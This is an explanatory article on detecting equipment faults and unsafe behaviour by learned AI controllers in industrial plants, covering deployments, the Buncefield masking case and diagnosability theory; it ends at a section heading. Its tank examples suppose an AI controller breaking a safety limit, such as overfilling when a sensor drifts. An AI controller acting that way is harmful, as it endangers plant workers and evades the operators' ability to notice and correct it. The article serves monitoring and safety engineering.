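# Detecting multiple simultaneous faults and unsafe behaviour in AI-driven industrial control

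## How an AI-run plant is controlled and what its monitors can see

Fault diagnosis is the branch of control engineering that uses measurements to work out whether equipment in a plant has failed, and which equipment. Refineries, chemical works, power stations and water systems depend on it because operators cannot see most of what happens inside pipes and vessels. They rely on instruments, which can also fail. The field developed in plants where engineers wrote every control rule by hand. In recent years, some companies have handed part of the control to software that learned its rules from data, or by trial and error in a simulator. The people who monitor these plants must watch for unsafe behaviour by the learned controller as well as equipment faults. The controller may behave unsafely even when the equipment is healthy, and both problems may occur at once.

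### The layers of control

The lowest layer of a plant's control system consists of sensors, which measure levels, pressures, temperatures and flows, and actuators, mostly valves and pumps, which change them. The next layer consists of regulatory loops. Each loop compares one measurement with a target, called the set point, and moves one actuator to reduce the difference, typically about once a second or faster. Loops usually use PID (proportional, integral, derivative) control, which calculates the actuator command as a weighted sum of the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. If the level in a tank should be 2 metres and the sensor reads 1.9, the loop opens the inlet valve a little and keeps opening it while the shortfall lasts.

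Supervisory control chooses the set points, working over minutes or hours and using many variables together. A distillation column may have dozens of loops, and the supervisory layer, often an optimiser with a mathematical model of the process, calculates the temperatures and flows that meet the product specification at the lowest cost. Operators in a control room oversee both layers through screens and alarms. They change set points, switch loops to manual and handle whatever the automation cannot. In most large plants the loops, displays and alarms run on one networked computer system, the distributed control system.

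An interlock is protective logic, separate from normal control, that forces the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. For example, a switch near the top of a tank shuts the inlet valve when liquid reaches it. An interlock may not act for years, so a failed one is hard to distinguish from a working one.

### Where AI now sits

At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several coordinated AI agents directly control the acid gas removal unit, according to Yokogawa (2025), the Japanese automation company that installed them. In such a unit, an amine solution absorbs hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from the raw gas, and steam then heats the solution to drive those gases off so that it can be reused. The agents use reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions during training, receives a numerical reward for good results, and gradually settles on a rule that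 turns plant readings into commands. Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator of the plant, checked their reliability, and then extended their control over the unit in three phases.

Yokogawa connected the AI agents to its CENTUM VP distributed control system to use the system's existing safety functions, and the interlocks remained fully intact, according to *AI agency*, a trade-press article in Engineer Live. An agent that drives the unit towards a limit should therefore trigger the same automatic shutdown as a human operator would.

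Yokogawa, the vendor, reports 10 to 15% less amine and steam, about 5% less power and a significant drop in manual intervention. It published these initial figures without a baseline, while the detailed evaluation was still under way. They cover only efficiency and stability, with no results for a failed sensor or a jammed valve. The drop in manual intervention suggests a steadier unit, but it also means that operators handle the unit less and have fewer chances to notice that something has changed. The approach is moving beyond individual projects, as AI functions have been a standard part of the CENTUM system since 19 November 2026, according to Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026).

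Evonik Oxeno, a subsidiary of the German chemicals company Evonik, uses a set of models named COMPAS to advise plant operators at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium. According to the company's magazine, Evonik Elements, engineers built a physical simulation of the process and validated it against operating data. They then ran it through more than a million operating scenarios and trained fast models to reproduce the results. Engineers call such models "grey-box" because they combine known physics with learned patterns. One of them covers the separation of 1-butene, a raw material that is hard to distil out of a mixture of similar molecules. The software takes in live process data and displays a recommended operating point that balances product quality against energy use on a dashboard, but the operator makes the final decision.

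Steam use per unit of product fell by around 6% in the first applications. The trade magazine Chemical Processing attributes a similar figure to an October 2026 journal paper, in which Evonik's researchers reported that daily steam consumption fell by an average of 6% after the dashboard was introduced in late 2024. The paper compares consumption before and after the introduction, so other changes at the plant over the same months could account for some of the drop. Evonik simulates so much because historical data covers only a fraction of the states a plant can be in, and some states have never occurred, according to Evonik Elements. This is more relevant to diagnosis than the steam saving, because failures are among the rare states, and records of two particular failures at the same time will usually be rarer still.

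Evonik has a second advisory project in Singapore, a pilot in which models from the software firm Imubit give operators information about catalyst life. Evonik and Imubit (2026) call it "open-loop", meaning the model's output goes to people and not to valves. Other suppliers set similar limits. Emerson (2026) sells agents for power and water plants that analyse alarms and recommend actions while operators stay in command. Automation World's *ABB Launches Automation Extended to Modernize Legacy DCS* reports that ABB keeps its AI decision support in a digital environment separate from the core control layer.

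Industrial AI is beginning to move from advice to control. Evonik is developing automatic transfer of COMPAS results to the control system. Honeywell has tested AI agents that act on the operator's behalf when something abnormal happens, in a live proof of concept at a petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026). Researchers have also begun to test language models in a supervising role.

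The evidence an AI leaves depends on whether it advises operators or controls the plant directly. An advisory model can leave a recommendation, an operator's response and a change in the plant, which an investigator can compare. Direct control leaves only commands and the readings that follow, with no operator response in between.

### Faults, unsafe behaviour and observations

A monitor is a system that turns observations into alarms or diagnoses and, in some designs, interventions. The observations include sensor readings, commands to actuators, and logged events such as an alarm or a pump start. They usually do not include the faults themselves. A leaking pipe produces no signal labelled "leak", so someone has to infer the leak from inconsistent readings.

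A fault is a lasting change in a sensor, actuator or other component that makes it behave outside its specification. Unsafe behaviour is an action or sequence of actions by the AI controller that breaks a written safety requirement, whether or not any equipment is faulty. A valve that jams half open has a fault. If the controller sets a working valve half open when a written requirement forbids it, that is unsafe behaviour without a fault. Both can occur together, as when a level sensor reads low and the controller overfills the tank as a result. The maintenance crew then needs to know about the sensor, and whoever is responsible for the controller needs to know that it kept filling the tank.

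Detection is establishing that something is wrong, and isolation is finding which fault or faults are responsible. Both commonly start from a residual, the difference between a measured value and the value a model predicts. If the model predicts a level of 2.0 metres and the sensor reads 1.8, the residual is −0.2 metres. In a healthy plant the residual stays near zero but is rarely exactly zero, because sensors are noisy and models are approximate, so a monitor needs a threshold below which it ignores the difference.

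Feedback control can mask a fault. If a small leak opens, a loop that controls liquid level will compensate by letting more liquid in, so the level stays steady while the inlet flow and valve command change. A monitor that receives only the level can miss the leak altogether, and the better the controller, the less the level changes. A learned controller that adjusts several valves at once may spread the compensation across them, so that each signal changes less.

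### Two failures at Buncefield

One failed instrument is often manageable because another instrument's reading contradicts it. Multiple failures are worse because the second may be in the instrument that would have exposed the first. This happened at the Buncefield oil depot, north of London, in December 2005. The official account of the causes is the Competent Authority's *Buncefield* (2011), which Britain's Health and Safety Executive and Environment Agency published jointly after the criminal cases ended.

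On the evening of Saturday 10 December, a pipeline was delivering unleaded petrol into Tank 912, which could hold 6 million litres. An automatic gauge measured the level and displayed it in the control room, and three alarms, set at successively higher levels, used the same reading. An independent high-level switch, set higher still, was an interlock meant to close the pipeline valves and sound its own alarm.

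At 03:05 on Sunday the gauge stuck at a level below all three alarm points, so none of the alarms could sound as the petrol continued to rise. The supervisors usually relied on alarms, so nothing prompted them to act. The switch should have stopped the flow next, but it never detected the petrol. By 05:37 the tank was overflowing through vents in its roof, and soon after 06:01 the vapour exploded, probably because a firewater pump sparked when it started. The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed nobody, and the fire lasted five days.

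The fault in the switch came from a check lever that was missing its padlock. In normal use, the tank's floating lid would rise and lift a weight, which raised a magnet that tripped the switch. Technicians tested the switch by raising the lever, which set off the alarm circuit just as a full tank would. Lowering the lever disabled the switch. Only a padlock held the lever in its horizontal working position between tests, and the installers seem to have mistaken it for an anti-tamper device and left it off. Without the padlock, the lever could stay in the lower position or fall into it after a test. The switch could therefore be disabled minutes after passing a test, while the records still showed a pass.

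Buncefield was a case of masking, in which one fault hides the observable effect of another. After 03:05, the gauge in the control room showed a constant level, as it would if nobody were filling the tank. The switch had not tripped, which was consistent with that reading because a working switch stays off while the liquid is below it. If the switch had worked, it would have tripped while the display still showed a level below the alarms, revealing that the gauge was stuck. A working gauge would have revealed the dead switch if its reading had climbed past the switch's height without a shutdown, although the gauge's own alarms would have sounded first. Because both devices had failed, neither contradiction could appear.

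Flow data would have contradicted the gauge. The supervisors had no independent display showing whether this pipeline was running or how fast, and shortly before the explosion its flow rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without their knowledge. Even at the lower rate, a tank that took the whole flow would have gained about 1,400 cubic metres between 03:05 and 05:37, nearly a quarter of its capacity, while the gauge showed no change. Later versions of the gauging system could raise an alarm when level and filling data did not match, which is a threshold applied to a residual.

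The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and they did not always log the fault. The Competent Authority observed that the unreliable gauge and the inoperable switch each made the site more dependent on the other, and that management never scrutinised the two together. It attributed the underlying causes to management. No AI was involved, but software that filled the tank to a target level using only that gauge would also have kept filling.

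### A tank with a leak and a drifting sensor

A much smaller tank is enough to make the problem exact. Its base has area A, one meter measures the inflow q_in and another the outflow q_out, and a sensor measures the level. Write h for the true level and y for the sensor's reading. Then

A · dh/dt = q_in − q_out − q_leak

y = h + b

The first line expresses conservation of volume, so the level rises at a rate set by what enters minus what leaves. The second line includes a sensor error b. In a healthy tank, q_leak and b are both zero. A leak makes q_leak positive, and the lost liquid bypasses the outflow meter. If the sensor drifts, b slowly moves away from zero in either direction. The tank can have no fault, a leak, sensor drift or both. For now we assume that the two meters are accurate, the inlet valve moves to its commanded position, and there is no high-level switch.

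Suppose A is 10 square metres, with 12 cubic metres an hour flowing in and 10 flowing out. The level should rise by 0.2 metres in an hour, say from 2.0 to 2.2 metres. If the reading reaches only 2.1 metres, the residual is −0.1 metres. If noise cannot account for that difference, a monitor can report that something is wrong, but it has not yet isolated the cause.

An AI controller receives y, q_in and q_out and sets the inlet valve to an opening that should hold the level near a target. The monitor receives the same three signals and the valve command. For safety, the true level, h, must never exceed 4 metres, and the controller behaves unsafely if it lets in enough liquid to break that limit. It can behave safely or unsafely under each of the four equipment conditions, so the monitor has eight situations to tell apart. Neither the controller nor the monitor receives h. If the sensor has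 drifted half a metre low and the controller holds the reading at 3.8 metres, the true level is 4.3 metres.

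## When a single fault can be diagnosed from observations

The small tank's monitor has to tell eight situations apart. Even the simplest part of this task, telling a leaking tank from a healthy one, may be impossible. If a leaking tank can produce exactly the same log as a healthy one indefinitely, no algorithm can find the leak, however much data or computing power it has. Engineers can check for this on a model of the plant before building a monitor.

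### A plant as states and events

The standard theory describes a plant as a finite automaton, a finite list of states and the events that move the plant between them. Some events, such as valve commands and alarms, are observable, meaning that they appear in the monitor's log. The fault itself is normally unobservable. Levels and temperatures vary continuously, but a model can often ignore their exact values and record only that a level has passed a mark. Sampath, Sengupta and colleagues (1996), in *Failure Diagnosis Using Discrete-Event Models*, modelled two heating, ventilation and air-conditioning systems in this way and found one diagnosable and the other not.

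Suppose the controller fills the tank until the reading reaches an upper mark, then drains it to a lower mark, and repeats. The log records "high" when the reading reaches the upper mark and "low" when it reaches the lower one. A leak may open while the tank drains, and it never closes. A leaking tank fills so slowly that a timer in the controller always expires before the level reaches the upper mark. The timer never expires in a healthy tank. Its expiry is a third event, "timeout".

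| State | Condition of the tank | Possible events |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Filling, healthy | high → 2 |
| 2 | Draining, healthy | low → 1, or leak → 3 |
| 3 | Draining, leaking | low → 4 |
| 4 | Filling, leaking | timeout → 5 |
| 5 | Still filling after the timeout, leaking | high → 3 |

The leak is always unobservable. The timeout is observable only if the controller logs it, and the diagnosis depends on whether it does.

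### The definition of diagnosability

Sampath's group had published the standard definition a year earlier, in 1995. Zhang (2021), in *A unified concurrent-composition method to state/event inference and concealment in discrete-event systems*, restates it for a general automaton. Let L be the set of event sequences that the plant can produce, and let P(s) be what remains of a sequence s after erasing its unobservable events. A fault f is diagnosable if there is a number k such that, for every s in L that ends in f and every continuation t with st in L,

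|t| > k ⇒ every u in L with P(u) = P(st) contains f.

Here |t| is the number of events in t. Once more than k events have followed the fault, every sequence that could have produced the log includes the fault. If the log includes the timeout, the leak meets this condition with k = 1, because the first event after the leak is "low", which a healthy tank also produces, and the second is "timeout", which only a leaking tank produces.

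The same k has to work for every run. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, describes a plant in which a warning always follows an error, but only after an arbitrarily long wait. A monitor would eventually find every error, but no single k would work for all runs. This can happen only if the model includes an extra assumption that the warning will come, beyond what its states and transitions enforce. In an ordinary finite automaton, eventual detection always implies a common bound. The bound matters in a plant because an overfilling tank leaves limited time to act. Since k counts events rather than minutes, an engineer still has to work out how long k events can take.

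Bounded detection also lets operators confirm, after a delay, that the plant was healthy. Bollig proves that a monitor can confirm every fault within D steps if and only if it can also confirm, throughout a healthy run, that the plant was fault-free D steps earlier.

If a fault is not diagnosable, then for every delay, some faulty run continues for at least that long after the fault with the same log as some fault-free run. In a finite automaton, a fault is diagnosable exactly when there is no ambiguous pair, meaning a run with the fault and a run without it that produce the same observations forever. The tank has such a pair if the controller does not log the timeout. The leaking run goes high, leak, low, timeout, high, low, timeout, high and so on, while the healthy run alternates between high and low. Both logs read high, low, high, low and so on.

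### The diagnoser

The 1995 work included a test based on a diagnoser, an automaton that reads the log and tracks every state the plant could be in. It labels each candidate state N if no fault has occurred on the way there and F if one has. To build the diagnoser, an engineer starts from the initial state, labelled N, and adds any state the plant could reach through unobservable events alone. The engineer then works out the next set of candidates for each observable event, and repeats this step for each new set until no more appear.

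When the log records timeouts, the tank's diagnoser starts at {1N}. After "high" the set becomes {2N, 3F}, because the leak may already have opened. After "low" it becomes {1N, 4F}. Another "high" returns it to {2N, 3F}, but only from state 1, because a tank in state 4 cannot reach the upper mark before the timer expires. A "timeout" instead gives {5F}, so the leak is certain.

This diagnoser can alternate between {2N, 3F} and {1N, 4F} forever only if the tank is healthy. A tank that is already leaking produces a timeout at the next filling, so the alternation does not prevent diagnosis. A lecture handout by Schmidt gives the general condition that a fault is diagnosable if and only if the diagnoser has no indeterminate cycle, meaning a loop of mixed sets that both a faulty and a fault-free run can follow indefinitely. If the log omits the timeout, "low" leads to {1N, 4F, 5F} and "high" leads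 back to {2N, 3F}. A leaking tank can then follow this loop through states 3, 4 and 5, so the cycle is indeterminate.

The drawback of a diagnoser is its size, because it may need a separate state for every possible set of candidates, and each extra plant state doubles the number of sets. A plant with 30 states has more than a billion sets, even without the labels. A monitor in service only needs to update the current set, so it can avoid building them all, but the test has to look for cycles among all the sets that can occur.

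### The twin-plant test

In 2001, Jiang and colleagues found a test that needs much less computation, called the twin plant, and Yoo and Lafortune published a similar test called the verifier a year later. Both compare two explanations of the log at a time instead of tracking all of them. *A Note on Fault Diagnosis Algorithms* (Cassez, 2010) describes one version of the procedure as follows.

1. Take one copy of the plant that can suffer the fault and records whether it has.
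2. Take a second copy and delete the fault from it.
3. Run the two together. An observable event can happen only if both copies take it at the same moment, while an unobservable event moves one copy alone.
4. Among the pairs of states that follow a fault, look for a cycle in which the faulty copy keeps moving. The fault is diagnosable if and only if there is none.

For the tank, each pair lists the faulty copy's state first. Both copies start at (1,1), and "high" takes them to (2,2). From there, "low" returns them to (1,1), while a leak moves only the faulty copy, giving (3,2). After the leak, "low" takes both copies to (4,1). If the log includes timeouts, the search ends here because the faulty copy can only time out and the healthy copy can only reach the upper mark, so they have no event in common. No cycle follows the leak, so the leak is diagnosable.

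If the timeout is not logged, the faulty copy times out alone at (4,1) and the pair becomes (5,1). Both copies can then take "high", which returns them to (3,2), a pair the search has already visited. The cycle (3,2), (4,1), (5,1), (3,2) comes after the leak, so the leak is not diagnosable. The events of each copy give the ambiguous pair from before. The remedy is to log the timeout, because a better algorithm could not help.

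Looking for a cycle works because the number of pairs is finite. If two runs stay indistinguishable for long enough, some pair must occur twice, and the plant could repeat the steps in between forever. The finite number of pairs also limits how long a diagnosis can take. Cassez states that if a fault in a plant with n states is diagnosable at all, it is diagnosable within 2n² steps. For the tank, that limit is 50 steps, though two are enough.

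With a smaller leak, the tank may sometimes reach the upper mark before the timer expires, which adds a transition "high" from state 4 to state 3. The fault is then no longer diagnosable, even with timeouts in the log. The search finds the cycle (3,2), (4,1), (3,2), because a leaking tank might fill before the timer expires every time. If each filling independently has an even chance of a timeout, the probability of ten fillings without one is below 0.1%, but the definition of diagnosability does not take probability into account. *Complexity of Detectability, Opacity and A-Diagnosability for Modular Discrete Event Systems* (Masopust and Yin, 2017) describes a weaker notion, A-diagnosability, which requires only that detection always remains possible, so that the probability of detection approaches one as the run goes on. The tank with the smaller leak is A-diagnosable.

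### How the cost grows

Cassez puts the running time of the diagnosability test for a single automaton at roughly the square of the automaton's size. Finding the shortest delay within which the fault can be diagnosed takes longer, up to the fourth power of the size with the same approach. Checking several fault types adds little running time if each is tested separately.

In the tank example, the timeout represented the length of a filling, but a timed automaton can represent durations directly. Cassez gives an example with two logged events, a and b. In one version, b follows a within 3 time units in every healthy run and later than that in every faulty run, so the delay is enough to diagnose the fault. In another version, the fault can occur earlier, and both a healthy run and a faulty run can produce b 2.7 units after a. Clocks also make diagnosability harder to decide. The problem is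 PSPACE-complete for timed automata, which means it can be solved with memory polynomial in the size of the model, but all known algorithms may need exponential time.

Large plants pose a similar problem, because engineers usually describe them as modules, such as pumps, valves and controllers, that run together. Ten modules with five states each can have up to 9.8 million combined states, and a twin-plant search might face 95 trillion pairs. But the search can hold one pair at a time, as two lists of ten local states, instead of storing them all. Masopust and Yin use this argument for strong detectability, which asks whether an observer can always eventually work out the plant's current state from the log, and show that the problem is PSPACE-complete for modular plants. The argument also applies to the twin-plant search, so the memory needed to check ordinary diagnosability is manageable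 too, though the time may not be.

A-diagnosability is even harder to check. Masopust and Yin prove that checking it is EXPSPACE-complete for modular plants, compared with PSPACE-complete for a single automaton, so no general algorithm for modular plants can run in polynomial time or memory. If each unobservable event belongs to only one module, the problem is PSPACE-complete. These are all worst-case results, and a particular plant may be far easier to check.

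### Plants that stop or fall silent

The diagnoser, the original twin plant and the verifier all assume deadlock-freeness and divergence-freeness. Deadlock-freeness means that some event is possible in every state the plant can reach. Divergence-freeness means that no loop consists entirely of unobservable events, so a running plant always produces another logged event eventually. A real plant can violate the first assumption if a unit trips and stays shut down, and the second if a pump that nobody logs switches on and off while everything else is idle.

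In 2011, Moreira, Jesus and Basilio published a test that they said did not need these assumptions. In *A remark on diagnosability verification*, Zhang (2026) refutes this claim with a small automaton that has one dead state and one unobservable loop. The automaton satisfies the definition of diagnosability, but the 2011 test reports that it does not.

A variant of the tank shows how such an error arises. Suppose a leak shuts the tank down permanently without any logged event, while a healthy tank may sit idle with its pump cycling forever, also unlogged. In the paired run, the leaking copy stands still while the healthy copy's pump keeps cycling. A search that accepts any cycle after a fault will report an ambiguous pair. But the definition applies only once more than k events have followed the fault, and no events follow the leak, so it counts as diagnosable by default. Zhang's earlier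 review attributes the verifier's dependence on the assumptions to its not recording which of the two copies makes each unobservable move. Cassez and Tripakis kept that detail in 2008 and could drop both assumptions.

One popular repair is to add an unobservable loop to every dead state so that the model never stops. Cassez recommends this and states that it leaves diagnosability unchanged, but Zhang's 2026 note shows that it can change whether a fault is diagnosable. In the idle tank example, the loop lets a leaking tank run forever with an empty log, exactly like a healthy one, so the leak is no longer diagnosable. This verdict is more useful to a plant operator because the log gives no sign of the leak. Some definitions require the log to reveal the fault even in a run that stops, so the added loop makes no difference under them. A claim that a plant is diagnosable is therefore incomplete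 without the convention used for runs that end.

### Continuous plants and barrier certificates

Reducing a continuous plant to a finite automaton means dividing every variable into intervals, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables. Zhong, Dong and colleagues (2024) instead work directly with the plant's equations in *Verification of Diagnosability for Cyber-Physical Systems*. Their plant moves in discrete time steps, and its inputs can take any value in a given range. A fault occurs when the plant first enters a given region of states, and the run counts as faulty from then on, even if the plant leaves the region.

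The definition has two parameters, a measurement tolerance δ and a delay K. A plant is δ-approximately K-diagnosable if the outputs of any run that enters the faulty region at step k, and any other run that stays out of it until at least step k + K, differ by more than δ at some step up to k + K. Zhong and colleagues also use δ as the largest error of a sensor reading, but this overstates the error the definition can tolerate. If each reading may be off by δ in either direction, two outputs up to 2δ apart can produce the same reading. When a plant meets the definition with δ = 0.5 °C, its faults can be diagnosed with certainty only if its sensors are accurate to 0.25 °C.

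Zhong and colleagues check whether a plant meets this definition by running two copies of it, as in the twin-plant test, and adding a counter. The counter starts when the first copy becomes faulty while the second is healthy and their outputs agree within δ. It advances at each further step where the outputs agree. If the outputs differ by more than δ, or the second copy also becomes faulty, the test discards the pair. The plant is diagnosable exactly when no pair of runs can bring the counter to its limit.

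There are infinitely many pairs of runs, so they can't be checked one by one. A hybrid barrier certificate instead uses a function B that assigns a number to each combination of two plant states and a counter value. B must be zero or less at every starting point, be greater than zero wherever the counter has reached its end, and never increase from one step to the next while the pair is still under consideration. If such a function exists, no pair can reach the end of the counter, so the plant is diagnosable. A second type of certificate proves that the plant is not diagnosable, using a function that keeps decreasing under suitable inputs until some pair of runs must reach the end of the counter.

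Both searches begin with a polynomial whose coefficients are unknown. One method picks sample states, finds coefficients that satisfy the conditions there, and uses a solver to look for a state where the conditions fail. It adds that state to the samples and repeats until the solver finds none. The other method works when the plant's equations are polynomials. It writes the conditions as sums of squares, which are never negative, and solves for all the coefficients at once. A failed search proves nothing about the plant, because a different polynomial might have worked.

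The case study models two heated rooms that start between 19.5 and 20.5 °C, with thermometers in both. The faulty region is where both rooms are between 24 and 26 °C. For δ = 0.5 °C, Zhong and colleagues report certificates showing that the plant is diagnosable within five steps but not within three.

The five-step result is inconsistent with the paper's printed equations. In those equations, a heater setting of about 0.210 holds both rooms at 23.9 °C, just outside the faulty region, and a setting of about 0.214 holds them at 24.1 °C, just inside. Rooms starting at 20 °C can reach either temperature within three steps. From then on, the two outputs always differ by less than 0.3 °C, so they form an ambiguous pair under the paper's definition, whatever the delay. No valid certificate of diagnosability can exist for this model as printed, so either a coefficient is misprinted or the numerical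 search went wrong. The accompanying simulation is easy to diagnose because both heaters run at half power and carry the rooms well into the faulty region without lingering at the boundary. The alarm comes one or two steps after the step at which the paper places the fault (the text and the figure caption differ).

The method is sound, but the example shows that a continuous plant can be diagnosed only if there is a gap between its healthy and faulty behaviour. For the tank, engineers can create this gap by setting a minimum leak size. Suppose the tank has a base of 10 square metres, accurate flow meters and a level sensor that may be off by up to 0.1 metres in either direction, and only leaks of at least 0.5 cubic metres an hour count as faults. The smallest such leak lowers the level by 0.05 metres an hour compared with a healthy tank. Because the same reading can fit two levels up to 0.2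 metres apart, a leaking tank could start 0.2 metres above a healthy one and fall to 0.2 metres below it, which takes eight hours, while giving the same readings. After that the leak is certain, provided that a leak is the only possible fault.

### Diagnosability and the accuracy of a detector

Bollig proves that a fault is diagnosable within D steps if and only if some rule that maps logs to yes or no never raises a false alarm and reports every fault within D steps. Diagnosability is thus a property of the plant and its log, whereas accuracy is measured for a particular rule on a particular set of runs. A rule can therefore be accurate on those runs even if the fault is not diagnosable, or inaccurate even if it is.

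Suppose the tank's controller does not log timeouts and 1% of runs include a leak. A detector that never reports a leak is right 99% of the time but useless. A neural network that receives only this log must give the same answer for both runs of an ambiguous pair, however much it is trained. If leaks in the test data happened to follow long periods of operation, the network might still score well by using the length of the log as a clue, but only while that pattern held. If the controller does log timeouts, a perfect detector is possible and easy to write, but a network trained on too few leaks could still miss them all.

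## What changes when several faults are present at once

A fault set is all the faults present at a given time. The tank can have a leak, a drifting sensor, both or neither, so it has four possible fault sets. With n possible faults there are 2ⁿ fault sets, so ten faults allow 1,024. One difficulty is the number of sets, and another is that two faults together can produce a log that neither would produce alone. Sometimes that log matches a healthy plant's.

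### Four questions about several faults

"Diagnosing multiple faults" can mean answering any of these questions:

- Has any fault occurred?
- Has one particular fault occurred, whatever else has?
- Exactly which fault set is present?
- In what order did the faults occur, and how often?

Grastien, Haslum and Thiébaux (2023), in *A More General Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, rank diagnostic questions by how much detail their answers keep. The sequence of faults shows how many times each fault occurred, those counts show which faults occurred, and that set shows whether anything failed. Each step discards information, so a less detailed answer does not generally settle a more detailed question.

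*Sequence-Oriented Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems* (Lamperti, Trerotola and colleagues, 2023) describes a small cooling system. A transducer measures the temperature and commands a valve to open when the temperature becomes high and to close when it returns to normal. The log records the transducer's correct commands and the valve's reactions, without distinguishing opening from closing. It omits wrong commands and any command that the valve ignores.

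Suppose the log reads "valve reacts, correct command, correct command". The valve reacted before any correct command, so the transducer must have sent a wrong one, a close command when it should have sent an open command. The transducer cannot send a new command until the valve has either reacted or failed to react to the last one. Since the log shows no reaction between the two correct commands, the valve must have failed to react to the first. Between those commands, the transducer may also have sent open commands when it should have sent close commands, any number of times, with the valve failing to react to each. The monitor can therefore establish two faults and their order with certainty, but not the full set of faults or how often the valve has failed.

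In another case that Lamperti and colleagues describe, diagnosis by fault sets leaves two possibilities, {a, b} and {b, c}. The corresponding sequences are [b, a, a, a, b] and [b, c, b]. A technician who has the sequences knows that b occurred first and last, and can tell which sequence is correct by checking whether c occurred in between.

Grastien and colleagues point out that establishing separately that two faults have occurred does not show which happened first. The order can matter in a power network, because a circuit breaker opening can explain a later voltage drop but not an earlier one.

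When faults come and go, a diagnosis needs to show whether they recurred. *A Unified Framework for Runtime Verification and Model-Based Diagnosis in LOLA* (2026) does this with a set of pairs, each giving a component and a time at which it was faulty. The simpler approach lists only the faulty components and treats each one's condition as fixed, so it would list Buncefield's gauge once, however often it stuck. This approach suits circuits whose parts far outlast the period of observation.

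### How one fault can hide another

A toy plant logs only two events, a and b. It produces ababab… when healthy, aaa… with fault 1 alone, and bbb… with fault 2 alone. Either fault can begin at any time, and both are permanent. If at most one of them can ever occur, both are diagnosable, because two a's in a row prove fault 1 and two b's in a row prove fault 2.

None of this determines how the plant behaves when both faults are present. The table gives three possibilities. "Yes" means a monitor can always determine the answer within a bounded delay.

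| Log with both faults | Any fault? | Fault 1? | Fault 2? | Exact fault set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aaaaaa… | yes | yes | no | no |
| ababab… | no | no | no | no |
| aabbaabb… | yes | yes | yes | yes, after a delay |

If both faults together produce aaa…, fault 2 is no longer diagnosable, because a run with both faults can look exactly like a run with fault 1 alone. The monitor can still detect fault 2 if it occurs first and the plant logs two b's before fault 1 begins, but diagnosability requires detecting every occurrence.

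If the two faults together produce ababab…, the same log as a healthy plant, the monitor can miss both. When they begin between the same two logged events, the log never changes. When fault 1 comes well before fault 2, the log changes to aaa… and later returns to ababab…. This return proves that fault 2 has occurred, because fault 1 is permanent and only fault 2 could have restored the pattern, but an operator might think that the trouble had cleared.

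When the log is aabbaabb…, the monitor can establish that both faults occurred but not always which came first, because two faults that begin between the same two events produce the same log in either order. If each fault alone produced aaa…, the monitor could always establish that something had failed, but never which fault it was.

### The single-fault assumption

The single-fault assumption is that at most one type of fault occurs in any run, so identifying one fault identifies the whole fault set. This assumption rules out every row of that table, and some published definitions depend on it. In *Active Fault Isolation for Discrete Event Systems*, Cao, Shu and Lin (2023) call a plant diagnosable if a monitor can establish that some fault has occurred, and isolatable if it can also establish the type. They make the single-fault assumption to keep isolation unambiguous. Their diagnoser therefore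 labels each possible state as healthy or with one fault type, and has no label for two types at once.

The argument for assuming one fault at a time is that double faults are rare. If two independent faults each have a 1% chance of occurring between services, both occur in only one service interval in 10,000. But an undetected fault can remain until a second one occurs, as the disabled switch did at Buncefield. Faults may also share a cause, such as the management failings behind both faults there.

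A method described as handling "multiple faults" may not cover simultaneous ones. In *Guaranteed Fault Detection and Isolation for Switched Affine Models* (2017), the "multiple-fault scenario" has several fault models, but only one is true. The method compares the models in pairs and finds how many samples it takes before the behaviour of each pair must differ. The largest of these numbers sets an upper limit on the time needed to isolate the fault. An engineer could cover simultaneous faults by adding a model for every combination of faults, but with ten possible faults this would raise the number of pairs from 55, for the healthy plant and the single faults, to 523,776, for all 1,024 combinations including the healthy plant.

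### Testing faults one at a time

Diagnosability can be tested one fault type at a time, without comparing every pair of fault sets. Cassez states that the problem for n fault types amounts to n problems with one type each. In *Active Prognosis and Diagnosis of Modular Discrete-Event Systems*, Hu, Miao and colleagues (2025) likewise consider a single class of faults and call this "not restrictive". Both statements are correct if the model includes the runs in which more than one fault occurs.

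When an engineer uses the twin plant to test whether fault 2 can be diagnosed, the copy without fault 2 must still allow fault 1, treated as an ordinary unobservable event. In the toy plant where the two faults together produce aaa…, the test then finds the ambiguous pair, a run with fault 1 alone and a run with both. If the engineer models only the healthy plant and each fault by itself, the model contains no such pair, so the test reports that fault 2 can be diagnosed even though it can go undetected in the real plant.

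Hu and colleagues model the plant by running complete component models together, so the plant model includes the combined runs without anyone having to list them. The plant model is only as accurate as the component models. For example, if an engineer wrote a pump model assuming that the valve works, it may be wrong about what the pump does when the valve is stuck.

Suppose now that every fault passes its test on a complete model, and that k further events are always enough to make any fault certain. Let F(t) be the set of faults that have occurred by the time of event t. Let D(t) be the set that the monitor declares, consisting of every fault that appears in all runs consistent with the log so far. Then

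F(t − k) ⊆ D(t) ⊆ F(t).

The right-hand side means that the monitor never declares a fault that has not occurred. This holds because the plant's actual run is one of the runs consistent with the log, so any fault that appears in all of those runs has occurred. The left-hand side holds because at least k events have followed every fault in F(t − k). By the definition of k, all the consistent runs now include each of these faults, so the monitor has declared them.

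Right after a new fault, the declared set may be incomplete for up to k events. But if it stays the same from event t to event t + k, it matched the true fault set at event t, because F(t) ⊆ D(t + k) = D(t) ⊆ F(t). Diagnosing each fault separately therefore gives the full fault set once no new fault has occurred for long enough.

Detecting several faults does not always establish the order in which they occurred. If the monitor declares each fault within k events of its occurrence, and declares two faults more than k events apart, the one it declared first also occurred first. With k = 5, a leak declared at event 40 must have occurred before a drift declared at event 46. If the monitor had declared the drift at event 43, either fault could have occurred first.

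Cassez notes that the usual definition of a diagnoser requires it to report a fault once the full delay has passed, but lets it report the fault, withdraw the report and report it again before then. Each report of a fault is correct even if the diagnoser later withdraws it, so a monitor that combines several diagnosers should keep each fault in its declared set after the first report. The delay may also need to cover the time log entries take to reach the monitor, which *Fault Diagnosis and Prognosis in Partially-Observed Discrete Event Systems with Delayed Observations* (2026) includes in its definition.

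### Masking in the tank

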